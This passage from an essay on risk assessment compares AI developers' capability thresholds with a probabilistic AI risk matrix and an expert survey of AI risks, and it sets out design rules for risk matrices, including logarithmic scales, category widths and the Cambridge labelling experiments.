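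The calculation assumes that tests are as likely to overstate a model's ability as to understate it. The Code's concern about tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability suggests that understatement is more common. If results are one standard deviation too low on average, even the developer with the safety margin misses a model at the threshold 26% of the time. A margin therefore has to cover bias as well as random error. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often have no safety margin.

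Developers also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires, which lead to outcomes such as stopping development or not releasing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic apply specific safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. A false alarm is more disruptive with a tripwire, so a developer that uses one has more reason to wait for evidence, although the harm that the tripwire is meant to prevent may be the most severe.

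### The case for capability thresholds

Developers have good reasons to start from capabilities. They can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, while the likelihood of an attack also depends on people outside the company. Some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical data. OpenAI says it created its framework to identify progress in capabilities and plan what to do as those capabilities emerge, and a company can make such plans without agreeing on a probability. Numbers can also create a false sense of precision, and Ziosi and colleagues cite Cox's criticism of matrices to support this.

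But developers can also ignore a risk because they don't know its probability. Cohere excludes AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves from its framework because it considers studies of how likely such abilities are to arise and cause harm "limited in their methodological maturity". Google DeepMind sets thresholds for misaligned AI but gives no explicit criteria for acceptable risk for them, because it considers the thresholds exploratory.

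AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticizes developers for typically comparing test results with thresholds instead of estimating the actual risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out outside factors, such as who might want to cause it. If attackers become more skilled or their costs fall, the risk from a model rises while its assigned level stays the same. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve developers at 10% or less for monitoring such changes.

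Some other industries set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits also form ladders with one axis, but they fix the severity and grade the likelihood. Most capability thresholds do not quantify either. Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals to derive capability thresholds from quantitative risk tiers and scenarios, which would keep the practical advantages of a ladder and give each level a stated risk.

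Some developers also judge a risk by how much their model adds to the existing risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI has a similar clause. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, although no single increase looks large.

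The frameworks also do not show how to combine risks. Developers mostly decide on each risk separately, but the Code also requires the overall risk to be acceptable. If ten independent risks each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%. This calculation requires probabilities, so it cannot be done with levels such as High and Critical.

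## What does a matrix built for AI risk do to the risks placed in it?

Capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit research group, has published a matrix that rates AI risks on both likelihood and severity. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. Their matrix has six severity levels, nine likelihood levels and ratings from 0 to 9:

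| Likelihood | Severity 1: from 1 death | 2: from 20 | 3: from 700 | 4: from 40,000 | 5: from 3.5 million | 6: from 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: from 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: from 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: from 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: from 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: from 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: from 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
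| 2: from 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: from 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: up to 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every likelihood level above the lowest spans a factor of ten. The severity levels get wider towards the top, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to about 143 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues got the boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding, so 21 × 34 = 714 became 700. They chose a steep progression because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

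### How assessors use it

Assessors work through a list of a system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its specialised knowledge and its access to tools. For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They write each answer as a scenario, a chain of steps from the AI system to the harm.

Assessors choose a severity level from a table that describes each level in deaths, money, lost jobs and other kinds of damage. For likelihood, they break the scenario into steps and combine the probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system can design a cyberattack that would kill 50,000 people, a 4% chance that someone then uses it for this, and a 10% chance that the attack succeeds. The likelihood is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.2%, or level 6, and the severity is level 4, so the rating is 6. All likelihoods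 refer to a period that the assessors fix at the start, such as one year or five. A spreadsheet, called the workbook, looks up the ratings and produces a report card with the highest rating for each group of aspects.

This calculation needs a specific likelihood for each step. If an assessor knows only that each of three steps has a likelihood between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the likelihood of the whole chain could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range covers three likelihood levels, so a risk at severity level 3 could be rated 2, 3 or 4.

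### The case for coarse bands

Wisakanto and colleagues defend their wide levels, or bands, by arguing that nobody has the records to support exact probabilities for unprecedented events. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. An assessor who chooses "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" claims to know only the order of magnitude, whereas writing 0.23% would claim knowledge that doesn't exist. Wide bands also spare assessors from working out an error margin for every figure. For a global catastrophe, even a very uncertain probability far below 1% can mean an enormous expected loss, so its exact value may hardly matter to the decision.

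They also criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for "coarse-grained risk categories" that make it hard to tell levels of concern apart. Ten ratings distinguish more than two or four capability levels do, so this is not quite a contradiction, but it shows that they recognise the drawback of coarse categories elsewhere.

The bands are wider than those of most matrices, but perhaps still narrow compared with assessors' uncertainty. By the same calculation as for floods, if estimates are typically within a factor of two of the truth, assessors misplace about 24% of risks in the middle likelihood levels and 11% of those in severity level 5. If estimates are typically within a factor of ten, which seems more realistic for an unprecedented event, the figures are 63% and 37%.

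The larger weakness is that the argument supports wide bands for the inputs but has little bearing on the rating. The authors cite probability bounds analysis as a precedent, which carries lower and upper limits through a calculation. For severity level 5 and likelihood level 5, this would give a range of 350 to 500,000 expected deaths, whereas the workbook gives a 6. The rating omits the uncertainty that justified the bands, and a reader who compares a 6 with a 7 will assume that the 7 is worse.

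### Reversals and jumps

That assumption can be badly wrong. A 12% chance of 800 deaths gets a rating of 7, and a 0.09% chance of 450 million deaths gets a 6. The expected losses are 96 and 405,000 deaths, so the lower-rated risk is more than 4,000 times as large.

This reversal comes from the spacing of the levels. Each step up in likelihood multiplies it by ten and each step up in severity multiplies it by 20 to 143, but in the upper rows either step usually raises the rating by only one. Three cells in a row, each one level higher in severity and one level lower in likelihood than the last, are therefore all rated 6, although their smallest expected losses are 7, 40 and 350 deaths. The IEC allows designers to give severity extra weight, but that cannot explain the reversal, because the risk with the lower rating is also the more severe one.

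The matrix can even rate a risk three points higher than one with a greater expected loss. A 9 in 100,000 chance of 3 million deaths has an expected loss of 270 deaths and is rated 4, while the accident with 96 expected deaths is rated 7.

Extra weight on severity could explain some other reversals. A 2 in 100 million chance of 600 million deaths (12 expected deaths) gets a 6, while a 90% chance of 600 deaths (540 expected deaths) gets a 5. Someone who thinks society should put avoiding civilisational disasters above almost everything else could defend this order, but would find it hard to defend how the same matrix treats the 450 million deaths.

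Two correctly placed risks in the AI matrix are always in the right order if their ratings differ by at least four. If risks are spread evenly over the cells above the bottom row, the ratings settle the order of about 40% of pairs. The grades in the health-service matrix from Northern Ireland settle just under 10% when risks are spread evenly over its cells. The AI matrix settles more pairs because its scales cover an enormous range, which makes it easy to tell a car crash from a world war. But among risks rated from 6 to 9, which would worry a regulator most, no difference in ratings guarantees the order.

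The matrix also has boundaries where the rating skips a number. At a likelihood of 1 in 2,000, an event that kills 490 million people gets a 6 and one that kills 510 million gets an 8. No risk in that row can get a 7. Nobody can predict the death toll of a global catastrophe to within 4%, so the choice between a 6 and an 8 would depend on little more than how the assessor rounds. Outside the bottom row, the rating jumps by two at nine of the 40 places where two cells meet at a severity boundary. It never jumps by more than one at a likelihood boundary.

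### Do the scales agree with one another?

Wisakanto and colleagues say that they translated the death tolls into equivalent amounts of other kinds of harm. For most levels the exchange rate is constant, but not for all of them:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 |
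| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | most people cannot earn a living |

The $40 billion in damage at level 4 is probably missing a zero. It is a tenth of what the usual rate of $10 million per death would give, while the 12 million lost jobs match the ratio of 300 per death at levels 1 and 2. The error matters for losses between $40 billion and $400 billion. A loss of $50 billion is equivalent to 5,000 deaths at the usual rate, but at a likelihood of 5%, the loss is rated 7 and the deaths are rated 6.

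The 15,000 lost jobs at level 5 must also be a mistake, since the usual ratio would give about a billion. An assessor is likely to notice this mistake, because the figure is lower than the one at level 3. The low rate at level 6 may be deliberate, because at $10 million per death the damage would have to reach $5,000 trillion, far more than the world's total wealth.

Some of the examples meant to help assessors judge likelihood are also misplaced. Seven heads in a row is listed under "1 in 100 to 1 in 10" but has a probability of 1 in 128. The poker examples of a straight flush and four of a kind seem to be swapped. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 47,000 but is listed two levels too high, so an assessor who calibrates on it would overrate a similarly likely risk by the same amount.

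Finally, the likelihood scale has no level for the four orders of magnitude between 1 in 100 million, where level 1 ends, and 1 in a trillion, where level 0 begins. A one-in-a-billion chance of 600 million deaths gets a 6 if the assessor rounds up to level 1 and a 0 if the assessor rounds down to level 0. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight-hours, lies in this gap. For AI, the gap probably does little harm at present, because hardly anyone could justify a claim that a risk is so small. An assessor can also avoid the gap by treating level 0 as "impossible" and putting everything else in level 1 or above.

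The scales could be corrected in a new version of the workbook without changing the rest of the method. The project's website, PRA for AI, dates version 0.9.1-alpha to November 2024 and announces version 0.9.2 for June 2025, with a more detailed list of hazards but no change to the rating tables. In November 2025, the site's home page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still listed 0.9.1-alpha as the workbook's version.

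### Highest estimates and written reasons

The matrix comes with a procedure for resolving disagreement. When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates and then adopt the highest one that someone can justify. This gives the team a consistent rule for a risk that straddles a boundary and protects against underestimation.

Taking the highest estimate also makes the rating depend on the size of the team. Suppose assessors' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. The higher of two estimates is then on average about 1.9 times the true value, and the highest of five is almost four times. Discussion should narrow this difference, but a system assessed by five people may still look riskier than an identical one assessed by two. Better estimates cannot remove the reversals either.

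The report card then shows the maximum rating over all scenarios, so that many harmless ones cannot dilute a dangerous one. That is a good reason not to take an average, but the maximum doesn't add up the risks of separate scenarios. If assessors describe the 12% chance of 800 deaths as ten separate routes to the same accident, each with a likelihood of 1.2%, every route gets a 6, so the more detailed analysis lowers the system's rating from 7 to 6. The workbook also prints a matrix with the number of scenarios in each cell, where a reader could notice the ten sixes. If one system has both the 800-death scenario and the 450-million-death scenario, the maximum comes from the first, which is by far the smaller risk.

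Written reasons are the most useful safeguard. Assessors must record their assumptions, evidence and calculations, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. A reader of that record can see that an estimate of 490 million deaths is close to a boundary, or recalculate the expected loss and discover a reversal. Wisakanto and colleagues insist that people read the report card with this record. But they also suggest that ratings could trigger mandatory safeguards or stop a release, and that regulators could use them to compare systems. People who use the ratings in these ways are likely to act on them before reading the record.

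No one yet knows how well assessors agree when they use the workbook. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from expert reviewers, who also asked for calibration exercises, but they do not report a trial in which several teams rate the same system.

### Spreading points over the levels

An assessor can divide the probability among several severity levels instead of choosing one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to do this for 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey, from the research group MIT FutureTech, had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated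 each risk.

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years. They did so once for "business as usual" and once on the assumption that organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. MIT FutureTech defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | at most minor injuries | below $10,000 |
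| Minor | moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | from 1 million deaths to human extinction | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

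These percentages depend heavily on where "Catastrophic" begins. It starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the usual rate in the matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues. Experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm would reach, so financial losses alone can make a risk catastrophic. The category also has no upper limit, so its 21.5% doesn't separate the probability of a costly financial crisis from that of human extinction.

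A loss of $50 billion falls between "Severe" and "Catastrophic", so it has no level. In a pilot test, "Catastrophic" started at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised its lower limit, but they did not extend "Severe" to match. They acknowledge the gap and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

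The number of levels may also have influenced the answers through partition dependence, the tendency to drift towards giving each level an equal share. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance but moves a fifth of the way towards 20 points per level. The expert's answer would then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. This drift would raise the smallest probabilities most, so it could have affected the finding that no risk falls below 5%. Saeri and colleagues give another possible reason for inflated figures: specialists tend to assign extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

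Even so, the points preserve information that a single choice of level would lose. The survey records the difference between an expert who puts 50 points on "Negligible" and 50 on "Catastrophic" and one who puts all 100 on "Substantial". Experts can put points on both sides of a boundary when a risk straddles it. Readers can also assign their own values to the levels later and recalculate the result.

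Much of this disappears again when the researchers summarise each distribution by its mean, which they calculate by numbering the levels 1 to 5, as if the steps between them were equal. In a worked example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the five levels have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which gives a mean of 2.55. If the last 5% moves from "Catastrophic" to "Severe", the mean falls only to 2.50. But if each level is valued at the lowest financial loss it covers, the expected loss falls from about $5 billion to $20 million. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers have the same mean severity, 3.49, although their chances of catastrophic harm are 21.5% and 16.6%.

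A matrix would discard even more of the experts' answers. One million deaths and $100 billion both fall in severity level 4 of Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix. If every catastrophe only just reached that size, all 18 risks with a probability of 10% or more would be rated 8, and the other six would be rated 7. The comparison is loose, because the matrix rates one AI system and the survey covers AI as a whole, but it shows how little the ratings would help a government choose among the 24 risks. They would also misrepresent the effect of precautions. According to the experts, pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points both for dangerous capabilities, to 12%, and for competition between developers, to 7%, but only the rating for competition would change, from 8 to 7.

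## Do more categories, or better-spaced ones, help?

A designer who finds that eighteen risks share a rating can split the categories. Suppose the council halves the width of each severity category in the example matrix from one decade to half a decade on the logarithmic scale, so that "100 to 1,000 deaths" becomes "100 to 316" and "316 to 1,000". If assessors' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 decades (a factor of two), the share of risks they misplace on severity rises from 24% to about 45%.

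The finer scale is much worse by that count, but the count ignores the size of each error. Being off by one category now means being off by a factor of about three instead of ten.

### The trade-off between width and error

A better measure is the distance between a risk's true severity and the severity that a reader infers from the matrix. Suppose the reader sees only the category and assumes the logarithmic midpoint, which is 316 deaths for "100 to 1,000". Two errors then separate the reader from the truth. One is the assessor's error, with standard deviation s. The other comes from rounding the estimate to the midpoint of a category of width w. If estimates lie evenly across the category, the rounding error is equally likely to be anywhere between −w/2 and w/2, and the average of its square is

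(1/w) × the integral of x² from −w/2 to w/2 = w²/12.

When true values lie evenly over many categories, the two errors are independent, so their variances add:

typical total error = √(s² + w²/12).

"Typical" error here means the root mean square. With s = 0.3, this error is √(0.09 + 0.083) = 0.42 decades for categories one decade wide and √(0.09 + 0.021) = 0.33 decades for categories half a decade wide. Without categories, it would be 0.30 decades.

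| Category width, in decades | Top of category divided by bottom | Misplaced share | Typical total error, in decades | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 12% | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 24% | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 45% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 69% | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 87% | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| no categories | – | – | 0.30 | 2.0 |

Finer categories therefore make misplacement more frequent but less serious, and narrowing them further soon brings little improvement. When a category is as wide as the standard deviation of the assessors' error, the total error is only 4% larger than with no categories. At twice that width it is 15% larger. At about three and a half times, rounding adds as much variance as the assessors' error does. If that error has a standard deviation of a factor of two, this width is 1.04 orders of magnitude, so categories spaced an order of magnitude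 apart, as is commonly advised, lose a noticeable amount of information.

Splitting categories helps much more when the estimates are accurate. If assessors are typically within 26% of the truth (s = 0.1), halving a one-decade category cuts the total error from a factor of 2.0 to 1.5. If they are typically within a factor of ten, as may be realistic for unprecedented events, halving the category barely reduces the total error, from a factor of 11 to 10.

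Splitting each category in two on both axes increases the example matrix from 25 cells to 100. For risks in the inner cells, this reduces the typical error in expected loss from a factor of 3.6 to 2.9, compared with 2.7 for unrounded estimates.

Some errors don't depend on the width of the categories. If the council builds a flood barrier whenever severity exceeds 1,000 deaths, adding other boundaries doesn't change the chance of putting a risk on the wrong side of that one. A finer scale also doesn't correct an assessor who always doubles the true value. To counter centring bias, Krisper suggests adding a more extreme category at the end of the scale, so that people who avoid the last category can still choose a high one.

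Finer scales also take more time to use. Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach*, describe hazard studies in the chemical industry where teams argue at length over a frequency category that is "no more than an educated guess". They also repeat a warning from the British safety regulator that extra categories can give a false impression of accuracy. But too few categories give many risks the same rating. Nicholls and Carroll point out that this does little harm at the extremes, since an organisation must reduce every intolerable risk anyway and can leave the broadly acceptable ones alone. Extra categories are most useful for the risks in between, where the organisation has to choose what to reduce first.

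### What logarithmic spacing changes

Splitting categories does not fix a bad rule for rating the cells. In the example matrix, a 0.19% chance of 95,000 deaths scores 5 and a 1.1% chance of 11 deaths scores 6, although the first risk has almost 1,500 times the expected loss of the second.

*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that a matrix with logarithmic axes distinguishes better between hazards whose risks differ enormously. If both axes rise by the same factor from one category to the next, the straight lines of equal expected loss run diagonally from corner to corner of the cells, and a designer can give every cell on a diagonal the same rating. The matrix below does this by keeping the severity scale of the example matrix, using steps of ten for likelihood as well, and adding the two category numbers instead of multiplying them.

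| Likelihood | 1 to 10 deaths | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100% | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 to 10% | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1 to 1% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01 to 0.1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.001 to 0.01% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Every cell scored 7 covers expected losses from 1 to 100 deaths, every 8 covers 10 to 1,000, and every 9 covers 100 to 10,000, so a correctly placed risk that scores 9 always has a larger expected loss than one that scores 7. The four risks with an expected loss of 6 deaths, which scored 10, 9, 8 and 5 in the example matrix, all score 7 here. The 0.19% chance of 95,000 deaths scores 8, and the 1.1% chance of 11 deaths scores 6.

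Adding the category numbers is valid here because each one is a rounded logarithm. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses the same method in its safety guidelines. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the IMO adds a frequency index to a severity index, and the sum can be read as the logarithm of the risk.

The matrix can still misorder two risks whose ratings differ by one. A 9.9% chance of 99 deaths gets a 6 and a 1.1% chance of 110 deaths gets a 7, but the expected losses are 9.8 and 1.2 deaths. When this happens, the lower-rated risk's expected loss is always less than ten times the other's. If risks lie evenly over the 25 cells, 61% of pairs have ratings at least two apart, and the matrix always orders these correctly. The share is smaller when more severe hazards are less likely, because more risks then lie along the same diagonal and get the same rating. Such ties don't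 help rank the risks, but they are better than the systematic reversals in Cox's example on linear axes.

Factor-of-two estimation errors on both axes still give a risk in an inner cell the wrong rating about 39% of the time, nearly always by one point. The council can limit the effect of these errors by, for example, colouring ratings up to 5 green, 6 and 7 yellow, and 8 and above red. Every green risk then has an expected loss below 1 death, and every red risk has an expected loss of at least 10. An assessor who places a risk one category too high on both axes raises its rating by two points, which is not enough to turn a green risk red.

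The result depends on likelihood and severity categories rising by the same factor. If the council keeps likelihood steps of a factor of five and severity steps of a factor of ten, a likelihood step is 0.7 times as large as a severity step on a logarithmic scale, and should count for 0.7 times as much. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.41 for likelihood and 0.59 for severity, close to the unexplained 0.4 and 0.6 in the US Army matrix. The match may be a coincidence, and the Army's weights make sense only if its categories rise by factors similar to the council's.

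A logarithmic axis also never reaches zero, so the lowest category needs a lower limit. If the council's bottom row covered everything below 0.01%, a one-in-a-billion chance of 95,000 deaths would score 6, the same as a 9% chance of 90 deaths.

### The Cambridge experiments

Better spacing helps only if readers notice it. Primatech, a process-safety firm, says practitioners tend to treat the levels as evenly spaced because the levels are usually labelled with ordinary numbers. Suppose one measure moves a flood from likelihood category 5 to 4, say from 40% to 10%, and another moves a different flood from category 3 to 1, say from 3% to 0.1%. The first measure lowers the likelihood by 30 percentage points and the second by fewer than 3, but someone who treats the categories as evenly spaced will think the second did more.

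Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 UK participants to test how often people make such mistakes. All the matrices used the five likelihood bands of the British register. Participants saw one or two flood risks, called A and B, and answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks or the effects of precautions.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats. On average, they got 7.6 of the 18 comparisons right with a standard matrix, 7.2 with a matrix of square cells, 7.2 with a short paragraph of text, and 7.75 with a "logarithmic" matrix, whose cells get larger towards the upper right. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. Sutherland and Protopopescu's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* gives the score for the standard matrix as 7 out of 18.

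The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, varied the format, the category labels and where the categories were explained. The format was the standard matrix, the matrix with growing cells, or text. The labels were either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The explanation was either in a separate legend or directly on the axes (or in the text). Everyone learned that each level was five times the one before, so people who saw the labels 1 to 5 had the same information as the others. The table shows the average number of correct comparisons.

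| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | in a legend | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | integrated | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | in a legend | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | integrated | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The geometric labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, about 0.7 standard deviations. Part of this gain could be trivial, since people can read the answer off the labels when asked how many times more likely A is than B. Sutherland and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without those questions, and most of the effect remained. One possible drawback is that people did very slightly worse at reading off a risk's likelihood or impact, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

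The shape of the cells mattered far less. Neither experiment found a significant difference between growing cells and the standard matrix. With geometric labels and the explanation on the axes, growing cells added only 0.2 correct answers. The British government still adopted growing cells for its 2020 risk register, according to Sutherland and Protopopescu. Putting the explanation on the axes seemed to help a little with matrices but to hurt with text, where it made the sentences long and dense.

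People who read a paragraph with geometric labels and a legend instead of a matrix got 10.9 comparisons right (last column), as many as with the best version of the standard matrix. For one or two risks, most of the benefit came from the numbers and little from the grid. A matrix may have a larger advantage when it shows thirty risks at once, but the experiments did not test that.

It is also unclear how much the labels help experienced users. Only 359 of the participants analysed in the second experiment had used risk matrices before, and people with experience did comparatively well with the standard format. Professional assessors may need practice with the new labels before they benefit. But participants showed little resistance to the geometric labels. While 42% preferred the ordinary ones, 35% preferred the geometric ones and the rest had no preference.

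None of the matrix designs changed what participants wanted to do about the risks. When they could lower either a flood's likelihood or its impact by one category at the same cost, they chose impact slightly more often, in about 55% of cases in the first experiment.

Multiplying geometric labels also gives a meaningful score, because the product is roughly proportional to expected loss. But the labels are accurate only if the categories rise by equal ratios. Labelling the top impact category 625 implies that it is five times as bad as the one labelled 125. The British register only ranks its impacts, so its designers would have to justify those ratios before using such labels.

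### Can good design rescue the matrix?

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all of Cox's criticisms but thinks most of them apply only to a matrix used on its own. He wants organisations to combine it with precise descriptions of each risk, explicit definitions of the categories, an order of preference among types of safeguard, and an estimate of what each safeguard costs and saves. The rating then draws attention to a risk, and a manager decides what to do about it. Talbot argues that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk comes third or fourth.

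In one of his examples of how this might work, a team rates the risk that an employee slips on water from a leaking pipe in the kitchen. They first consider it unlikely, then check the incident reports and find more than seven such accidents in ten years. They also realise that an injury would lead to an internal inquiry. The rating rises from "very low" to "low", which still looks unimportant, but a plumber costs so little that the organisation should fix the pipe anyway. The discussion and the records improved the decision, even though the rating alone would have discouraged the repair.

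Talbot's reply to Cox on ranking is weaker. He claims that no tool can unambiguously compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, which is true of hazards of similar size. But if hazards are spread evenly across the logarithmic matrix above, someone using unrounded estimates with factor-of-two errors on both axes could order about three quarters of pairs with at least 95% confidence.

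He also thinks independent teams will probably reach similar rankings if they define the risks and categories well. Ball and Watt found persistent scatter in ratings of leisure hazards, which is the main evidence against this. They conclude that in this field matrices may create only an "artificial and even untrustworthy picture" of which hazards matter most. If the scatter comes from differences in people's worldviews, as they think, neither clearer definitions nor better spacing will produce agreement.

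The two sides may disagree partly because they have different hazards in mind. How dangerous a playground should be depends on values, since people can reasonably differ over how to weigh a broken arm against the benefits of climbing. Values matter less in estimating how often a valve fails. But the analysts in the airbag study still agreed poorly about ordinary workplace hazards.

The safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm is more a reformer of risk matrices than a defender, though he is often counted among the defenders. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) summarises his 2015 recommendations: colours that always rise with likelihood and severity, logarithmic scales, and continuous diagrams in place of separate categories. Using continuous diagrams would mean giving up the matrix in its usual form. According to Nicholls and Carroll, Duijm also argues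 that categories make qualitative assessments too subjective.

Neither camp can point to a study of how matrices affect results. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) reports that researchers who reviewed matrices in its papers found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. The Cambridge experiments show that some labels help people understand a matrix better, but it remains unknown whether organisations that use such a matrix have fewer accidents or spend their safety budgets better.

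### Design rules that the evidence supports

Companies that rate the risks of chemical processes have no official or industry-wide standard for their matrices, so according to Primatech they design them intuitively and arbitrarily. The calculations and experiments support a few rules for designing a matrix.

The categories need numerical boundaries, because people disagree about what words like "unlikely" mean. Each category should begin where the previous one ends. If there is a gap between two categories, assessors have to guess where to put values that fall in it, as they do with a loss of $50 billion in MIT's survey on AI risks. A value exactly on a boundary would still fit both categories, so assessors also need a rule for which one to use.

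Each category boundary should be a constant multiple of the one before, preferably the same multiple on both axes. Equal ratios make the diagonals of the matrix correspond to equal expected loss and justify geometric labels. The best category width depends on how accurately assessors can estimate. On a logarithmic scale, a category about twice as wide as the standard deviation of their errors loses little information. If that standard deviation is a factor of two, each boundary should be about four times the one before. The British register uses steps of five, which is close to ideal if its estimates are that accurate.

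When a range straddles two categories, assessors need a shared rule so that those who agree on the range also choose the same row. With ratio scales, the natural choice is the category that contains the range's logarithmic midpoint. A more cautious rule uses the highest category that the range touches, but this raises many ratings. With factor-of-two errors, the top of a 90% range lies 0.49 decades above the estimate, so about half of all risks would move up a category if each category spans one decade. The council could reserve the cautious rule for boundaries that trigger important safeguards.

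Assessors should also write down their estimate and range before they look at the matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people who know the matrix's layout may choose values that give a lower rating and attract less scrutiny from managers. It suggests drawing error bars on the matrix to show uncertainty, which would also let readers see when a risk straddles a category boundary.

Before anyone uses the matrix, the designer should calculate the smallest and largest expected loss in each cell and compare them with the ratings. This takes minutes in a spreadsheet and reveals the worst reversals, such as the one in the AI matrix between 96 and 405,000 expected deaths. If a rating deliberately departs from expected loss, the designer should write down why, so that others can tell it from a mistake.

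Adding or multiplying category numbers is not valid when the numbers only give an order. Talbot agrees that such numbers have no mathematical meaning beyond ranking, but he adds them in his own example and says that multiplying them would lead to the same priorities. In fact, the two methods can rank risks in opposite orders. A risk in categories 1 and 5 has a sum of 6 and a product of 5, while one in categories 2 and 3 has a sum of 5 and a product of 6. If each category is a fixed multiple of the one below it, the designer can add the category numbers, weighted by the size of the steps, or multiply labels that increase by the same ratios. Otherwise, it is safer to rate each cell directly.

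The last check is to move the boundaries slightly and rate the same risks again. In the drilling example, a small change in spacing reordered the risks. If the council moves all the inner boundaries of the example matrix by 25%, first up and then down, about 20% of risks change severity category at least once and about 28% change likelihood category. Many of these changes will not affect the council's decisions. Where one does, the council should go back to the estimates, because the original rating depended on where the boundary was placed.

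## Do continuous estimates avoid the problems?

A rating can depend on where a boundary lies only if someone has turned an estimate into a category. The council could instead show the estimate on a continuous scale, either as a point with a range around it or as a curve covering every possible loss.

### From a cell to a curve

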